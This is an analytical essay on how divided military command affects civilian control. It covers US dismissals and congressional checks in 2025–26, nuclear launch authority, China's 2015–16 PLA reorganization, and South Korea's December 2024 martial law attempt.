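| Chief of naval operations | Hegseth fired Admiral Lisa Franchetti in February 2025 | The Senate confirmed Admiral Daryl Caudle in August 2025 |
| Army chief of staff | Hegseth fired General Randy George in April 2026 | Trump nominated General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief, in November 2026 |
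| Secretary of the Army | Dan Driscoll resigned on August 31, 2026 | An acting secretary held the post in September 2026 |
| Secretary of the Navy | The post had no confirmed holder in September 2026 | Hung Cao, the acting secretary, had his confirmation hearing in November 2026 |
| Joint Staff director for strategy, plans and policy | The Pentagon fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia in October 2026 | The Pentagon referred him for prosecution over alleged leaks |

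Basu reported that Driscoll resigned after months of clashes with Hegseth over the Army's leadership and modernization. His departure left the Army without a Senate-confirmed civilian or military head during a war. The Congressional Research Service noted on September 11 that both the Army and the Navy had acting secretaries and that the Army's vice chief was doing the chief's job. LaNeve's formal nomination came on November 17, more than seven months after George's removal (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve formally nominated for Army chief of staff role*).

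Counts of the people removed under Hegseth vary with who is included. By The Washington Post's count, the administration had dismissed more than two dozen top officers under him by early September. Only two of the service chiefs he had inherited remained by then, the heads of the Marine Corps and the Space Force. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* put the number at "at least 20", including civilians and people who resigned. Hegseth claimed a much larger reduction in a speech on September 30, saying that the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals by firing them or cutting their positions, as CBS News reported in *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department*. *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026) reported that two months later neither his office nor the services would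 say whether they were meeting his 20 percent target.

None of these dismissals required separate commanders for raising forces and using them. President Lincoln removed General George McClellan in November 1862, although McClellan had both trained the Army of the Potomac and led it in battle. A President or Secretary can use the power to dismiss subordinates whether or not those jobs are divided, subject to legal limits on how far a demotion may go.

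The division may still make some dismissals less disruptive. Hegseth fired George, the Army's chief of staff, about a month into the war with Iran. George was not commanding the soldiers fighting it, so the operational line could continue without him. If he had been commanding them, his removal would have interrupted the campaign, and a Secretary might have hesitated. The same reasoning applies to vacancies. Most of the posts in the table that were empty or had acting holders in 2026 were on the administrative line, where neglect affects training, equipment and repairs only later. This is an inference from the structure, and no public account of George's dismissal indicates that Hegseth reasoned this way.

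Officers with operational duties have left too. General Christopher Donahue, the head of Army forces in Europe and Africa, unexpectedly gave up his command after only 18 months (Sampson, 2026, *Gen. Christopher Donahue to unexpectedly relinquish command of Army Europe and Africa*). His headquarters belongs to the Army but serves two combatant commands, so he worked in both lines of command.

Hegseth has also intervened in promotions further down the ranks. By late August 2026 he had personally removed at least 45 officers from that year's promotion lists, according to The New York Times. NBC News then reported that he had blocked more promotions in the preceding weeks, including those of more than a dozen Black, Hispanic or female officers. After he intervened in the selection of new admirals, John Cordle, a retired Navy captain, objected in *Defense secretary's Navy flag board actions are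 unprecedented and deeply troubling* (2026) that one person had acted "without justification or explanation" and had rebuked the Navy's leaders and its promotion process. Cordle wrote as a critic, but the practice he described is unusual, because political leaders have traditionally left these lists largely to the services.

Control over careers can give the Secretary influence over officers on both sides of the division. The officers who train a brigade and those who later command it in battle come from the same services and rise through the same promotion lists. If both know that the Secretary reads those lists closely, they have the same reason to avoid displeasing him. Requiring a second officer's consent is then less useful because that officer is less independent.

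Officer promotions and assignments were the last issue fought over before the 1986 Act passed. According to Locher, the services saw that if they kept full control of careers, little would change whatever laws Congress passed. Navy officers at the time called a joint assignment the "kiss of death", and the head of Central Command testified that none of the thousand positions on his staff had attracted a volunteer. Congress responded by regulating the careers of joint officers as well as changing the chain of command.

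Sylvia's case concerns a different route for dissent, leaking to the press. He worked on the Joint Staff, which belongs to neither line. According to an internal Pentagon report that Axios disclosed, he failed four polygraph tests and admitted leaking to two reporters. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* recounts that one of the articles concerned Hegseth's removal of military leaders. Any government may punish the disclosure of secrets, whatever its chain of command. But objections in the orders book are classified, so a Secretary who deters leaks also makes people outside the executive branch less likely to learn that his commanders disagreed with him.

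Basu concluded that the turmoil had strengthened Hegseth's position. Parnell called the idea that the department was in disarray "completely baseless". The two judgments are about different things. Hegseth could have gained a great deal of power over his subordinates, and faced less resistance from them, while their forces became less capable, with fewer ships and missiles to send. The Associated Press reported that the war had used up 65 percent of the US stock of Patriot interceptors by early September, although Parnell denied that there were shortages.

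### The plan to merge combatant commands

In December 2025, The Washington Post reported a Pentagon plan to cut the combatant commands from eleven to eight. The plan would put European, Central and Africa Commands under a new International Command, and combine Northern and Southern Commands in an Americas Command. This was in line with Hegseth's wish for fewer generals and admirals in the most senior posts.

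Merging commands would make the Secretary's job easier because fewer commanders would report to him, but it could also take some decisions away from him. In August 2026 the head of European Command objected to losing forces to Central Command, and only the Secretary and the President had authority over both commands. Under an International Command, both headquarters would answer to one four-star officer, who could settle such a dispute before it reached a civilian.

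The merger would leave the Secretary with fewer subordinates, each controlling more. If dividing lower command concentrates authority at the top, merging commands should partly reverse that. But the new commander would still depend on the services for trained forces, and the Secretary would still choose between that commander's needs and those of the Pacific. The President could also dismiss the new commander as easily as any of the officers being replaced.

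The mergers had not happened by September 2026. The Congressional Research Service was still calling the plans "reported" and noted that they could be affected by a pending Senate bill that would write five regional commands into law.

Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would add a twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is to set up its own component of the new command. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines for firming up the plan two months after Hegseth proposed it. Until the Pentagon carries out a merger, the number of commanders who report directly to the Secretary is therefore set to grow.

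## What limits the Secretary and the President?

The Constitution also separates raising forces from using them, but it gives the two jobs to Congress and the President, who cannot dismiss each other at will. Under Article I, Congress raises and supports armies, provides and maintains a navy, declares war, and makes rules for the forces. Under Article II, the President commands them. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress has used its powers to write the chain of command into law.

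When a service chief and a theater commander disagree, the Secretary can settle the dispute with an order. Congress and the President have no common superior who can do this, since no person or body can command or dismiss both. A President cannot dissolve Congress or fire a senator. Congress can remove a President only through impeachment by a majority of the House and conviction by two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate has never convicted a President. Courts can rule on which branch holds a power, but they command neither branch.

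Each branch therefore needs the other's cooperation for anything that lasts. The President has the advantage in short operations because Congress has already paid for today's forces, and a President can use them before Congress agrees on a response. Similarly, in the invented country, the army chief's refusal to prepare troops was useless once they were trained.

### Money

Article I limits appropriations for the army to two years. Many of the founders feared a standing army that a ruler could keep without the legislature's consent, and the limit means each new Congress must vote again on funding the army. The limit does not apply to the navy, and executive branch lawyers have long read it as covering soldiers' pay and upkeep but not weapons, which Congress often funds for longer periods.

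Congress votes on most military pay every year, service by service. A draft bill for fiscal 2027 from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would give the Army $56.1 billion for personnel, the Navy $42.9 billion and the Marine Corps $17.6 billion. In January 1958, President Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he wanted Congress to make all appropriations to the Secretary of Defense instead, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Congress kept the separate accounts, which limit how much money a Secretary can shift between the services without congressional approval.

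These accounts give Congress strong control over the size of each service but weaker control over any particular operation. The cost of one operation can be spread across several services' accounts for fuel, repairs and pay, and the Congressional Research Service found that Congress has no public way to track the combatant commands' spending directly. The U.S. Code (2024) has a section on budget proposals for the combatant commands, but the Secretary decides which activities the proposals include.

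Congress can still stop a specific operation by cutting off its funding. In 1973 it banned spending on combat in or over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after August 15. President Nixon had vetoed an earlier cutoff, and he accepted this one only when Congress tied it to money the government needed. Such a ban needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Either house can refuse on its own to approve any new money, but that would also stop soldiers' pay, so members have good reason to avoid it.

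Presidents can also look for money elsewhere. When appropriations lapsed in October 2025, the Trump administration paid troops with about $8 billion in unspent research funds. Congress also often doesn't fully use its power over spending. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal 2025 was the first time the military spent a whole year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely extends earlier funding.

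### The bill to fix the regional commands in law

The President now creates combatant commands on the Chairman's advice, and must notify and brief Congress within 60 days of creating or substantially changing one. That requirement has a wartime exception, according to PolicyRisk's *Combatant Commands*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation. In its fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress slowed the reported plan to merge commands by limiting the money for consolidation.

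The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027, *S. 4784* (2026), would go further and establish five geographic commands by statute. According to PolicyRisk, these include the commands for Africa, Europe and the Central region, which the Pentagon reportedly planned to put under one International Command. If the bill passed, the Secretary could not merge the three without a new act of Congress. That would limit how he may reorganize the department, but it would also keep him as the lowest-ranking official with authority over all three commanders.

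The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 in June. On July 14 a motion to move toward debating it received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats blocked it because they objected to the war in Iran. Blocking it also delayed new limits on the Secretary of Defense.

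The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, with instructions to attach a disputed voter identification law. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, included a section on oversight of the geographic commands. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the November spending draft, *Defense, 2027*, still cited S. 4784 by its bill number.

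S. 4784 would also forbid cuts to US forces in Korea or Europe until the Secretary certifies to Congress that the cuts are in the national interest, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Secretary could therefore lift the ban himself. The information Congress would receive may be more useful. The Chairman and the regional commanders would have to assess the risks independently, and the Pentagon would have to report which forces it had moved out of Pacific Command since May 2025. The head of that command objected to such transfers in August 2026, in a classified document that Congress had no part in writing.

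### Appointments and acting officials

The Senate must confirm the Secretary of Defense, the service secretaries, the service chiefs and the combatant commanders. This makes it harder for a President to replace people who object with people who will not. The Senate cannot stop a dismissal, but it can refuse to confirm the successor.

A President can get around this for a time with acting officials. The general law on vacancies lets an acting official fill most civilian posts for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is before the Senate. When a service chief's post is empty, the vice chief can do the job, as happened in the Army in 2026. An acting official who wants the permanent post also depends on the President for the nomination. An acting official may be able to carry out an improper order within a few weeks, but that is not enough time to rebuild a service around one leader.

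Congress has also set qualifications for some posts. A combatant commander must have the joint specialty, a qualification for work across the services, and must have completed a full joint tour as a general or admiral. Section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the President waive both requirements in the national interest.

A single senator can greatly slow appointments. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for most of the year to protest a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. The Pentagon kept the policy, and the delay mainly affected officers who had not written it.

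### Losing a post and losing a commission

The Joint Chiefs serve "at the pleasure of the President," so a President can remove them without showing they did anything wrong. Congress has responded mainly by requiring the executive branch to explain such decisions. Under the U.S. Code, a President who removes a combatant commander early must give Congress notice and a reason within five days. PolicyRisk describes the same requirement for members of the Joint Chiefs. A similar rule covers the services' top military lawyers, three of whom Hegseth removed in February 2025, according to Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025). A July 2026 Congressional Research Service note covers promotions and further rules the Senate committee has proposed.

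| Action | What Congress must receive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a combatant commander or a member of the Joint Chiefs early | Notice and a reason within five days | In force since December 2025 |
| Removing a service's top military lawyer | Notice and a reason | Part of the fiscal 2026 act |
| Removing a name from a promotion board's report for reasons other than misconduct | Notice | Part of the fiscal 2026 act |
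| Removing other generals and admirals in important posts early | Notice within five days and a detailed report within 30 | Proposed in S. 4784 |
| Withholding a nomination or promotion for more than 30 days | A written explanation | Proposed in S. 4784 |

None of these rules gives Congress a vote on the removal. The first was already in force when Hegseth fired the Army's chief of staff in April 2026. An explanation can still help members decide whether to hold a hearing or oppose the next nominee. A vague one would help them little, which is probably why the Senate committee wants a more detailed report.

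Officers have more protection against losing their commissions than against losing their posts. In peacetime, the President cannot dismiss a commissioned officer from the armed forces without the sentence of a general court-martial. In wartime, the President can order the dismissal without one, though it is debatable whether an undeclared war counts. An officer dismissed by presidential order may demand a trial, and if the President does not convene a court-martial within six months, the dismissal becomes an administrative discharge.

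Three- and four-star officers hold their rank because of their post. If they lose the post and receive no comparable one, they revert to their permanent rank, usually two stars, or retire. An admiral who refuses an order risks losing command, but the President cannot easily take away the admiral's commission.

### The chiefs' right to go to Congress

Congress assigns many duties directly to the service secretaries. The Secretary of Defense may not substantially transfer or abolish functions that Congress has assigned by law, so he could not give all Army recruiting to Southern Command, for example. The President can set that rule aside when hostilities are under way or imminent. The service secretaries also perform their duties under the Secretary of Defense's control. These statutes therefore guarantee that someone in the Army Department will recruit soldiers, but they do not let that person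 ignore the Secretary's lawful instructions.

Eisenhower fought over these provisions in 1958. That May, he attacked parts of a House committee's bill in his *Statement by the President on the Defense Reorganization Bill* (Eisenhower, 1958). One clause would have made the Secretary of Defense control each military department through that department's own secretary, which Eisenhower called a "legalized bottleneck." Another would have let any one of the Joint Chiefs have a planned transfer of a combat function classed as major by disagreeing with it. The transfer would then have had to wait for 60 days of congressional session, during which Congress could reject it without the President's signature. Eisenhower complained that this gave "astonishing authority" to one military man.

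Eisenhower used the phrase "legalized insubordination" only for a clause about access to Congress. The clause protected the right of any service secretary or member of the Joint Chiefs to take recommendations about the department to Congress on his own initiative, after informing the Secretary of Defense. Eisenhower objected that it invited officials to defy the President and the Secretary, and that it suggested "Congress hopes for disobedience and interservice rivalries." He asked the House to delete it.

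Congress kept the right, and section 151 of the U.S. Code (2023) still gives it to each member of the Joint Chiefs. In July, Eisenhower said the final bill met all his recommendations "except in relatively minor respects," so he apparently decided the clause was not worth losing the bill over. When he signed the law in August, he ordered the Secretary to send reports about changes in statutory functions to the President before sending them to Congress (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Department of Defense Reorganization Act*).

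Eisenhower's complaint makes sense if the department should have a single head. The clause lets a chief who loses an argument before the Secretary appeal to Congress, when otherwise he could appeal only to the President. Congress controls the chief's service budget, and the Secretary cannot dismiss it. The Secretary still decides, but he must consider that the chief might persuade Congress to change the law or the budget. The right to appeal outside the department therefore weakens the concentration of authority at its top.

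The Senate strengthens this line to Congress at confirmation hearings, where it customarily asks senior officers to promise to give their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's. But speaking up may hurt a chief's career. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff from 1953 to 1955, criticized Eisenhower's cuts to ground forces in testimony to Congress, and Eisenhower did not give him another term. Chiefs must also inform the Secretary first, which gives the Secretary time to respond. The right to make recommendations does not allow a chief to disclose classified orders in public.

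Section 151 gives the right to approach Congress on their own mainly to the leaders who prepare forces, because the combatant commanders do not sit on the Joint Chiefs. Of the four leaders who objected in the orders book in August 2026, only Admiral Caudle had this right. The other three, all regional commanders, could speak frankly to Congress only if a committee called them to testify.

### Courts and unlawful orders

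Courts can limit a President who uses the military in ways a statute does not allow. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a ship, even though he had followed instructions issued under President John Adams, because those instructions went beyond what Congress had authorized. In 1952 it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. In December 2025 it refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued. A lower court had blocked that deployment within days, so judges can act quickly.

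These cases involved private property or the use of troops at home. Judges have been much less willing to rule on decisions to fight abroad. When soldiers and members of Congress have sued over those decisions, judges have usually dismissed the suits, holding that the plaintiffs had no right to sue or that the elected branches should decide. Courts also depend on the executive branch to obey their rulings.

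The threat of prosecution is a weak limit on a President in office. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Officers who carry out an order do not share this immunity, but the President can pardon them for federal crimes.

Service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An officer who carries out an order that any person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful cannot use obedience as a defense. An order to shoot prisoners is plainly illegal, but an order to deploy to a war that Congress has not authorized generally is not. Military courts have barred soldiers who refused to deploy from arguing in their defense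 that the war was illegal.

This duty works best against orders that are both criminal and obvious. A President can make an order less obvious by obtaining a supporting legal opinion, or by dividing the work so that nobody below sees the whole plan. In the invented example, troops sent to surround the legislature might be told to protect a public building. Officers with doubts would normally consult military lawyers, so the independence of those lawyers is important, which is why Congress pays attention to their removal.

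### Nuclear launch

The Air Force and the Navy train the crews who operate US nuclear weapons, and Strategic Command is the combatant command responsible for using them. Only the President can order their use. Procedures call for the President to consult advisers if there is time, but neither the Secretary of Defense nor anyone else has to agree. The crews are always ready, so the Air Force and the Navy cannot delay an order by refusing to prepare them.

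Nobody below the President can launch nuclear missiles alone. In a control center for Minuteman land-based missiles, a crew of two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all. The crew also needs codes contained in the launch order to unlock the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained that a squadron has five crews and that two of them are enough to launch its missiles. Three crews could therefore refuse without stopping the launch.

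Under this design, the crews in the invented example are much more likely to carry out an order from above than to conspire to launch without one. Suppose each officer independently refuses a valid order with probability 0.3. A two-person crew then obeys with probability 0.49, and the chance that fewer than two of the five crews obey is about 0.20. Now suppose each officer has a 0.1 chance of being willing to launch without orders. The chance that at least two full crews are willing is only about 0.001, and they would still lack the codes. In reality, the Air Force selects and drills its crews to follow valid orders, so refusals are probably much rarer than this. Other squadrons, submarines and bombers could also carry out the President's order.

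The main argument for giving one person this authority is speed. A missile launched from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner. After the military detected and confirmed an attack, the President might have less than ten minutes to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. Defenders of the arrangement add that an enemy might be tempted to attack if retaliation required a group to agree. They also want an elected civilian, rather than a general, to make the decision.

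The argument from speed is much weaker when the United States would strike first, because the President then usually has more time. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized one. Opponents reply that allies rely on the threat of first use to deter a large conventional attack, and that a President might need to act against an enemy who is about to launch. Some also argue that Congress cannot restrict the commander in chief this way. Congress has not passed the bill.

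In 2018, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the Secretary of Defense to certify that an order to strike first was valid and the Attorney General to certify that it was legal. This would add two people who could refuse, but the President can dismiss both. The Markey–Lieu bill would be a slower but stronger check on a first strike, because it would require the consent of Congress, which the President cannot dismiss.

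At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, said that officers could refuse an illegal nuclear order, but he could not say what would happen next. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, suggested that the President could respond by replacing the commander or the Secretary. The President could still do so under the Markey–Lieu bill, but a commander would have a much clearer legal reason to refuse a first-strike order that Congress had not approved.

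## What happened in China and South Korea, which made a similar division?

China and South Korea both separate the officers who prepare forces from those who use them, and only people at the top have authority over both groups. Xi Jinping introduced the division in China in 2015 and 2016, while he was tightening his control of the army. He and one general are now the only members of the country's highest military body. South Korea had had its division for more than thirty years when President Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to the legislature in December 2024. The division did not stop him, but the attempt failed within hours, and he is awaiting an appeal ruling on a life sentence.

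### China's two chains of command

The Central Military Commission, chaired by Communist Party leader Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Until 2015, the PLA kept a structure that China had copied from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s (Saunders and Wuthnow, *China's Goldwater-Nichols?*, 2016). Four general departments handled staff work, political work, logistics and armaments. Together they also ran the ground forces, which had no headquarters of their own. The General Staff Department combined command with training, mobilization and strategic planning, so its chief helped both to prepare soldiers and to command them. The navy and the air force controlled their own fleets and aircraft in peacetime, and in theory would have handed them to joint commanders in a war.

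Xi announced the end of this system in three steps. On December 31, 2015, he gave the ground forces their own headquarters and made the missile branch a full service, the Rocket Force. On January 11, 2016, he replaced the four general departments with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the commission. On February 1, he replaced seven military regions with five theater commands.

Chinese sources sum up the new arrangement by saying that the commission manages, the theaters fight and the services build forces. Two chains run from the commission to the same troops, one through the theaters and the other through the service headquarters. For a ship in the East China Sea, for example, the navy now trains the crew and the Eastern Theater Command controls operations.

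Saunders and Wuthnow compared this with the US reform of 1986 but noted several differences. China's theaters cover only Chinese territory, so the Joint Staff Department in Beijing apparently directs operations farther away. A commission formally holds the highest authority, rather than a single commander in chief. The Chinese army also has political commissars and party committees, which are supposed to take part in every key decision, so unit commanders had to share decisions even before the reform.

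Before the reform, the chief of the General Staff came close to being the lowest common superior for command and training in the ground forces, because his department handled both. A theater commander and a service chief now have no common superior below the commission. In this respect, China fits the argument about divided command better than the United States does, because Xi abolished a powerful military office that had combined the two functions.

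Saunders and Wuthnow found two motives for the reform, and the first was to fight wars better. The US military's joint operations in the first Gulf War had impressed Chinese planners. Chinese analysts thought the dominance of the ground forces and the lack of a permanent joint command were holding their military back.

The second motive was political control. According to stories from Chinese military sources, Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had been a "figurehead". Two vice chairmen of the commission, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, had supposedly kept him out of decisions while taking huge bribes for promotions. Saunders and Wuthnow also saw a wider problem. Senior officers at the commission, the general departments and the regions had too much power and did not always respond to orders from the center.

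They classed the theater commanders' new authority over forces from every service as a measure for joint warfare. Their list of measures for political control includes the abolition of the general departments, a stronger chairman, and the transfer of auditors and discipline inspectors to the commission. On this reading, Xi's main reason for separating the preparation of forces from their use was to win wars, and he relied more on other parts of the same package to secure his control.

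Xi did present the reform as a way to limit power inside the army. In a speech introducing it, he said that decision-making, enforcement and supervision should be separate and act as checks on one another. Until November 2014, the army's auditors worked under the General Logistics Department, which did most of the spending and was among the most corrupt parts of the system. Moving them to the commission let them investigate the logistics chiefs more freely. But Xi chairs the commission, so the move gave them no way to check him.

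### What the division added to purges and party rules

Xi began strengthening his position by other means before he changed the structure. At its first executive meeting under Xi, in November 2012, the commission added the "chairman responsibility system" to its work rules, according to Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*. Xu and Guo had both fallen by the summer of 2015.

Under this rule, the chairman is responsible for all of the commission's work, commands the armed forces, and decides every major military question. China's state constitution has contained a version of it since 1982, but the party added it to its own charter only in 2017. Under Hu, and to some degree under Jiang Zemin before him, the vice chairmen handled much of the work with considerable freedom.

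The vice chairmen now have little freedom. The chairman must approve troop operations and senior appointments, and he must sign every document issued in the commission's name. He also approves the commission's executive meetings and their agendas. A vice chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

A 2014 regulatory document added three mechanisms to make the rule work. Lower bodies must request instructions and report back, inspectors check whether they comply, and an information service sends verified reports upward. These mechanisms are meant to give the chairman real as well as formal authority. Snape notes that they can cause backlogs if subordinates send up too many requests.

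Party doctrine also now requires one person to lead the party and chair the commission. From 1981 until Xi took over, different people held the two posts more than a third of the time. Jiang kept the chairmanship until 2004, two years after Hu became party leader, so an officer could have received conflicting wishes from two men who both spoke for the party. The requirement matters a great deal for control of the army, but it is unrelated to the separation of services from theaters.

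Xi could probably have controlled an undivided General Staff too, because he could dismiss officers and a rule required his approval for every troop operation. But a dismissed general's successor inherits all the powers of the office and may misuse them in the same way. Splitting the office prevents this because no successor, however disloyal, gets all of those powers.

Snape also argues that the reforms gave Xi a more direct channel to the troops. Xi no longer has to send orders through the general departments, and he has taken the title of commander in chief of the joint operations center. But the more direct channel came mostly from abolishing the departments. Xi could have spread their functions over fifteen bodies and still let the navy control its own fleets in peacetime. He took a further power from the service chiefs by moving the fleets and aircraft to the theaters, and this part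 of the change most resembles the US division.

Xi's existing power also helped make the reform possible. Bureaucratic resistance had helped keep earlier changes small. This time, an anti-corruption campaign was already under way in the army, and Saunders and Wuthnow wrote that it served as a warning to officers not to resist. The order of events suggests that the division was at least as much a result of concentrated power as a cause of it.

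The new structure also did not end the purges. In January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department, under investigation. The army's newspaper accused them of trampling on the chairman responsibility system, though what they did is unclear. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that China's parliament removed both men from the state commission on August 28, leaving two active members of the original seven. The party has a parallel commission, and the two work as a single institution. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that on October 29 the party promoted General Zhang Shengmin, the commission's only remaining member besides Xi, to its Politburo.

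That leaves two people in charge of a very large organization. The 2016 structure placed 25 bodies under the commission: fifteen departments and offices, five theaters, four services, and a separate force for space and cyber operations. Aghion and Tirole's model of overloaded superiors suggests that Xi may have nearly all the formal authority while others decide many questions in practice. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken charge of key commands, but that many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders.

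Snape warned against assuming that the empty seats weaken Xi's decisions. The rules had already reduced the other members' influence, and the theaters have their own expertise. Her point about information is harder to judge because outsiders can't see how well the reporting system works. Officers who have just watched two of the most senior generals fall may be reluctant to report bad news.

China's experience therefore shows something about a leader's control over his officers, but little about whether dividing command can restrain the leader. The National People's Congress formally votes on the members of the state commission after the party has chosen them. No body outside the party can refuse Xi the use of the army, whereas South Korea has bodies that can refuse its president.

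### South Korea's law before December 2024

South Korea's Armed Forces Organization Act (Ministry of National Defense, 2011, English version) sets out the powers of the President, the defense minister, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the service chiefs in separate articles. The chairman has far more power than his US counterpart, who commands nobody. The Joint Chiefs command and supervise the combat units of the army, navy and air force, according to the ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper*. The service chiefs run their own services, but under the Act they do not have operational command of those combat units.

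In South Korea, orders for operations go from the President and the defense minister to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then to the services' operational commands. *Joint Chiefs of Staff (South Korea)* notes that these orders bypass each service's headquarters. The minister is therefore the lowest official with authority over both the chairman, who uses forces, and the service chiefs, who prepare them. South Korea divides command of operations less than the United States does, since one officer does the job that the United States splits among eleven combatant commanders.

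Martial law can change this arrangement. Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, reproduced by the Asia Pacific Forum, allows the President to proclaim martial law in a war or a similar national emergency. The President must notify the National Assembly without delay and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members ask for this.

South Korea's Martial Law Act lets the President appoint any serving general as martial law commander, on the defense minister's recommendation and after the cabinet has deliberated. The commander normally answers to the minister, but answers directly to the President if martial law covers the whole country.

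According to Asia Business Daily's *Why was the Army Chief of Staff appointed as Martial Law Commander*, most people expected the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to be martial law commander. He outranks every other officer, and his staff included a martial law division. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* also listed martial law among the tasks of the Joint Chiefs. But military intelligence officers had recommended the army chief of staff in a controversial plan that became public in 2018. They reasoned that the commander should have no readiness duties and should lead a service without current operational missions.

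In normal times, the army chief has no operational duties, so he cannot command troops in the field. Under the plan, his lack of such duties qualified him to command them against civilians. Legally separating the job of providing forces from the job of commanding them gives little protection if the President can put a force provider in command whenever he declares an emergency.

### The night of December 3

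Yoon's defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had held the post for three months. He had attended the same high school as Yoon and run the presidential security service. Kim wanted martial law and, by several accounts, led the operation.

Shortly before the declaration, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he announced his decision without inviting discussion (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He notified nine other members too late or not at all. Some of those present objected, but the law required only that the cabinet deliberate, so they could not veto the decision.

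At 10:23 p.m. Yoon went on television, and by 10:30 he had declared martial law across the country. Right after the speech, the minister met with commanders and told General Park An-su, the army chief of staff, that Park was now martial law commander. Park testified that he had learned of martial law from the broadcast. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Claims "Mandated by the President"*, Park said the minister then took command of the troops himself and claimed that the President had delegated that authority to him.

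The minister also gave Park a proclamation banning all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Martial law in South Korea allows special measures over the executive and the courts, but not over the legislature. Park suggested a legal review, and the minister told him it had already taken place. Park changed only the starting time, and the proclamation took effect at 11 p.m.

The minister directed the troops from a control room under the ministry. Soldiers from the Special Warfare Command and the Capital Defense Command went to the Assembly, and Defense Intelligence Command soldiers went to the National Election Commission. The Defense Counterintelligence Command organized teams to arrest politicians.

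In peacetime, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Kim Myung-soo, had operational command over the special forces and the capital's defense troops. Yang writes in *President Park An-su and 17 Others Suspended from Duty* that the minister "passed over" him. The minister apparently also bypassed the special chain of command for martial law, which runs from the President straight to the martial law commander, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon accepts Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun's resignation, names successor* (2024) pointed out. Park, the martial law commander, told lawmakers two days later that he had not ordered the deployment or known about it.

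The minister thus sidelined both the officer who normally uses forces and the officer Yoon had just appointed to use them. He did not need either one's agreement, because the commanders below them took his calls and obeyed. Yoon also gave orders directly to a lower commander. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi Ki-chul, 2026) reports that a court found Yoon ordered Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, to have soldiers enter the chamber and carry lawmakers out one at a time. Lee gave a subordinate an order to that effect.

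Park did contribute by asking the national police chief to block access to the Assembly. After the proclamation, the police closed the gates to everyone, including lawmakers, many of whom climbed over the fence. Helicopters landed special forces on the grounds before midnight. At about 12:30 a.m., soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture.

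At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew soon afterwards, which the vice minister said was on the minister's order. Yoon did not announce that he would comply until about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law.

### Why the attempt failed

Many of the soldiers were reluctant. The court that later convicted the commanders accepted in Lee's favor that he had told his troops to go unarmed and that they used no direct force at the scene. But it attributed the lack of force mainly to resistance from citizens and to how passively field officers and soldiers carried out their mission. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led troops under Lee, testified to the Constitutional Court that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge instead of going to the Assembly. Park had forbidden the special forces to use stun guns or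 blank rounds.

These men could slow the operation down without controlling a separate chain of command. Cho was several levels below the minister in the chain that the minister was using. He made a difference because only about two and a half hours passed between the declaration and the vote, which left the minister little time to find out that a unit had stopped and replace its leader.

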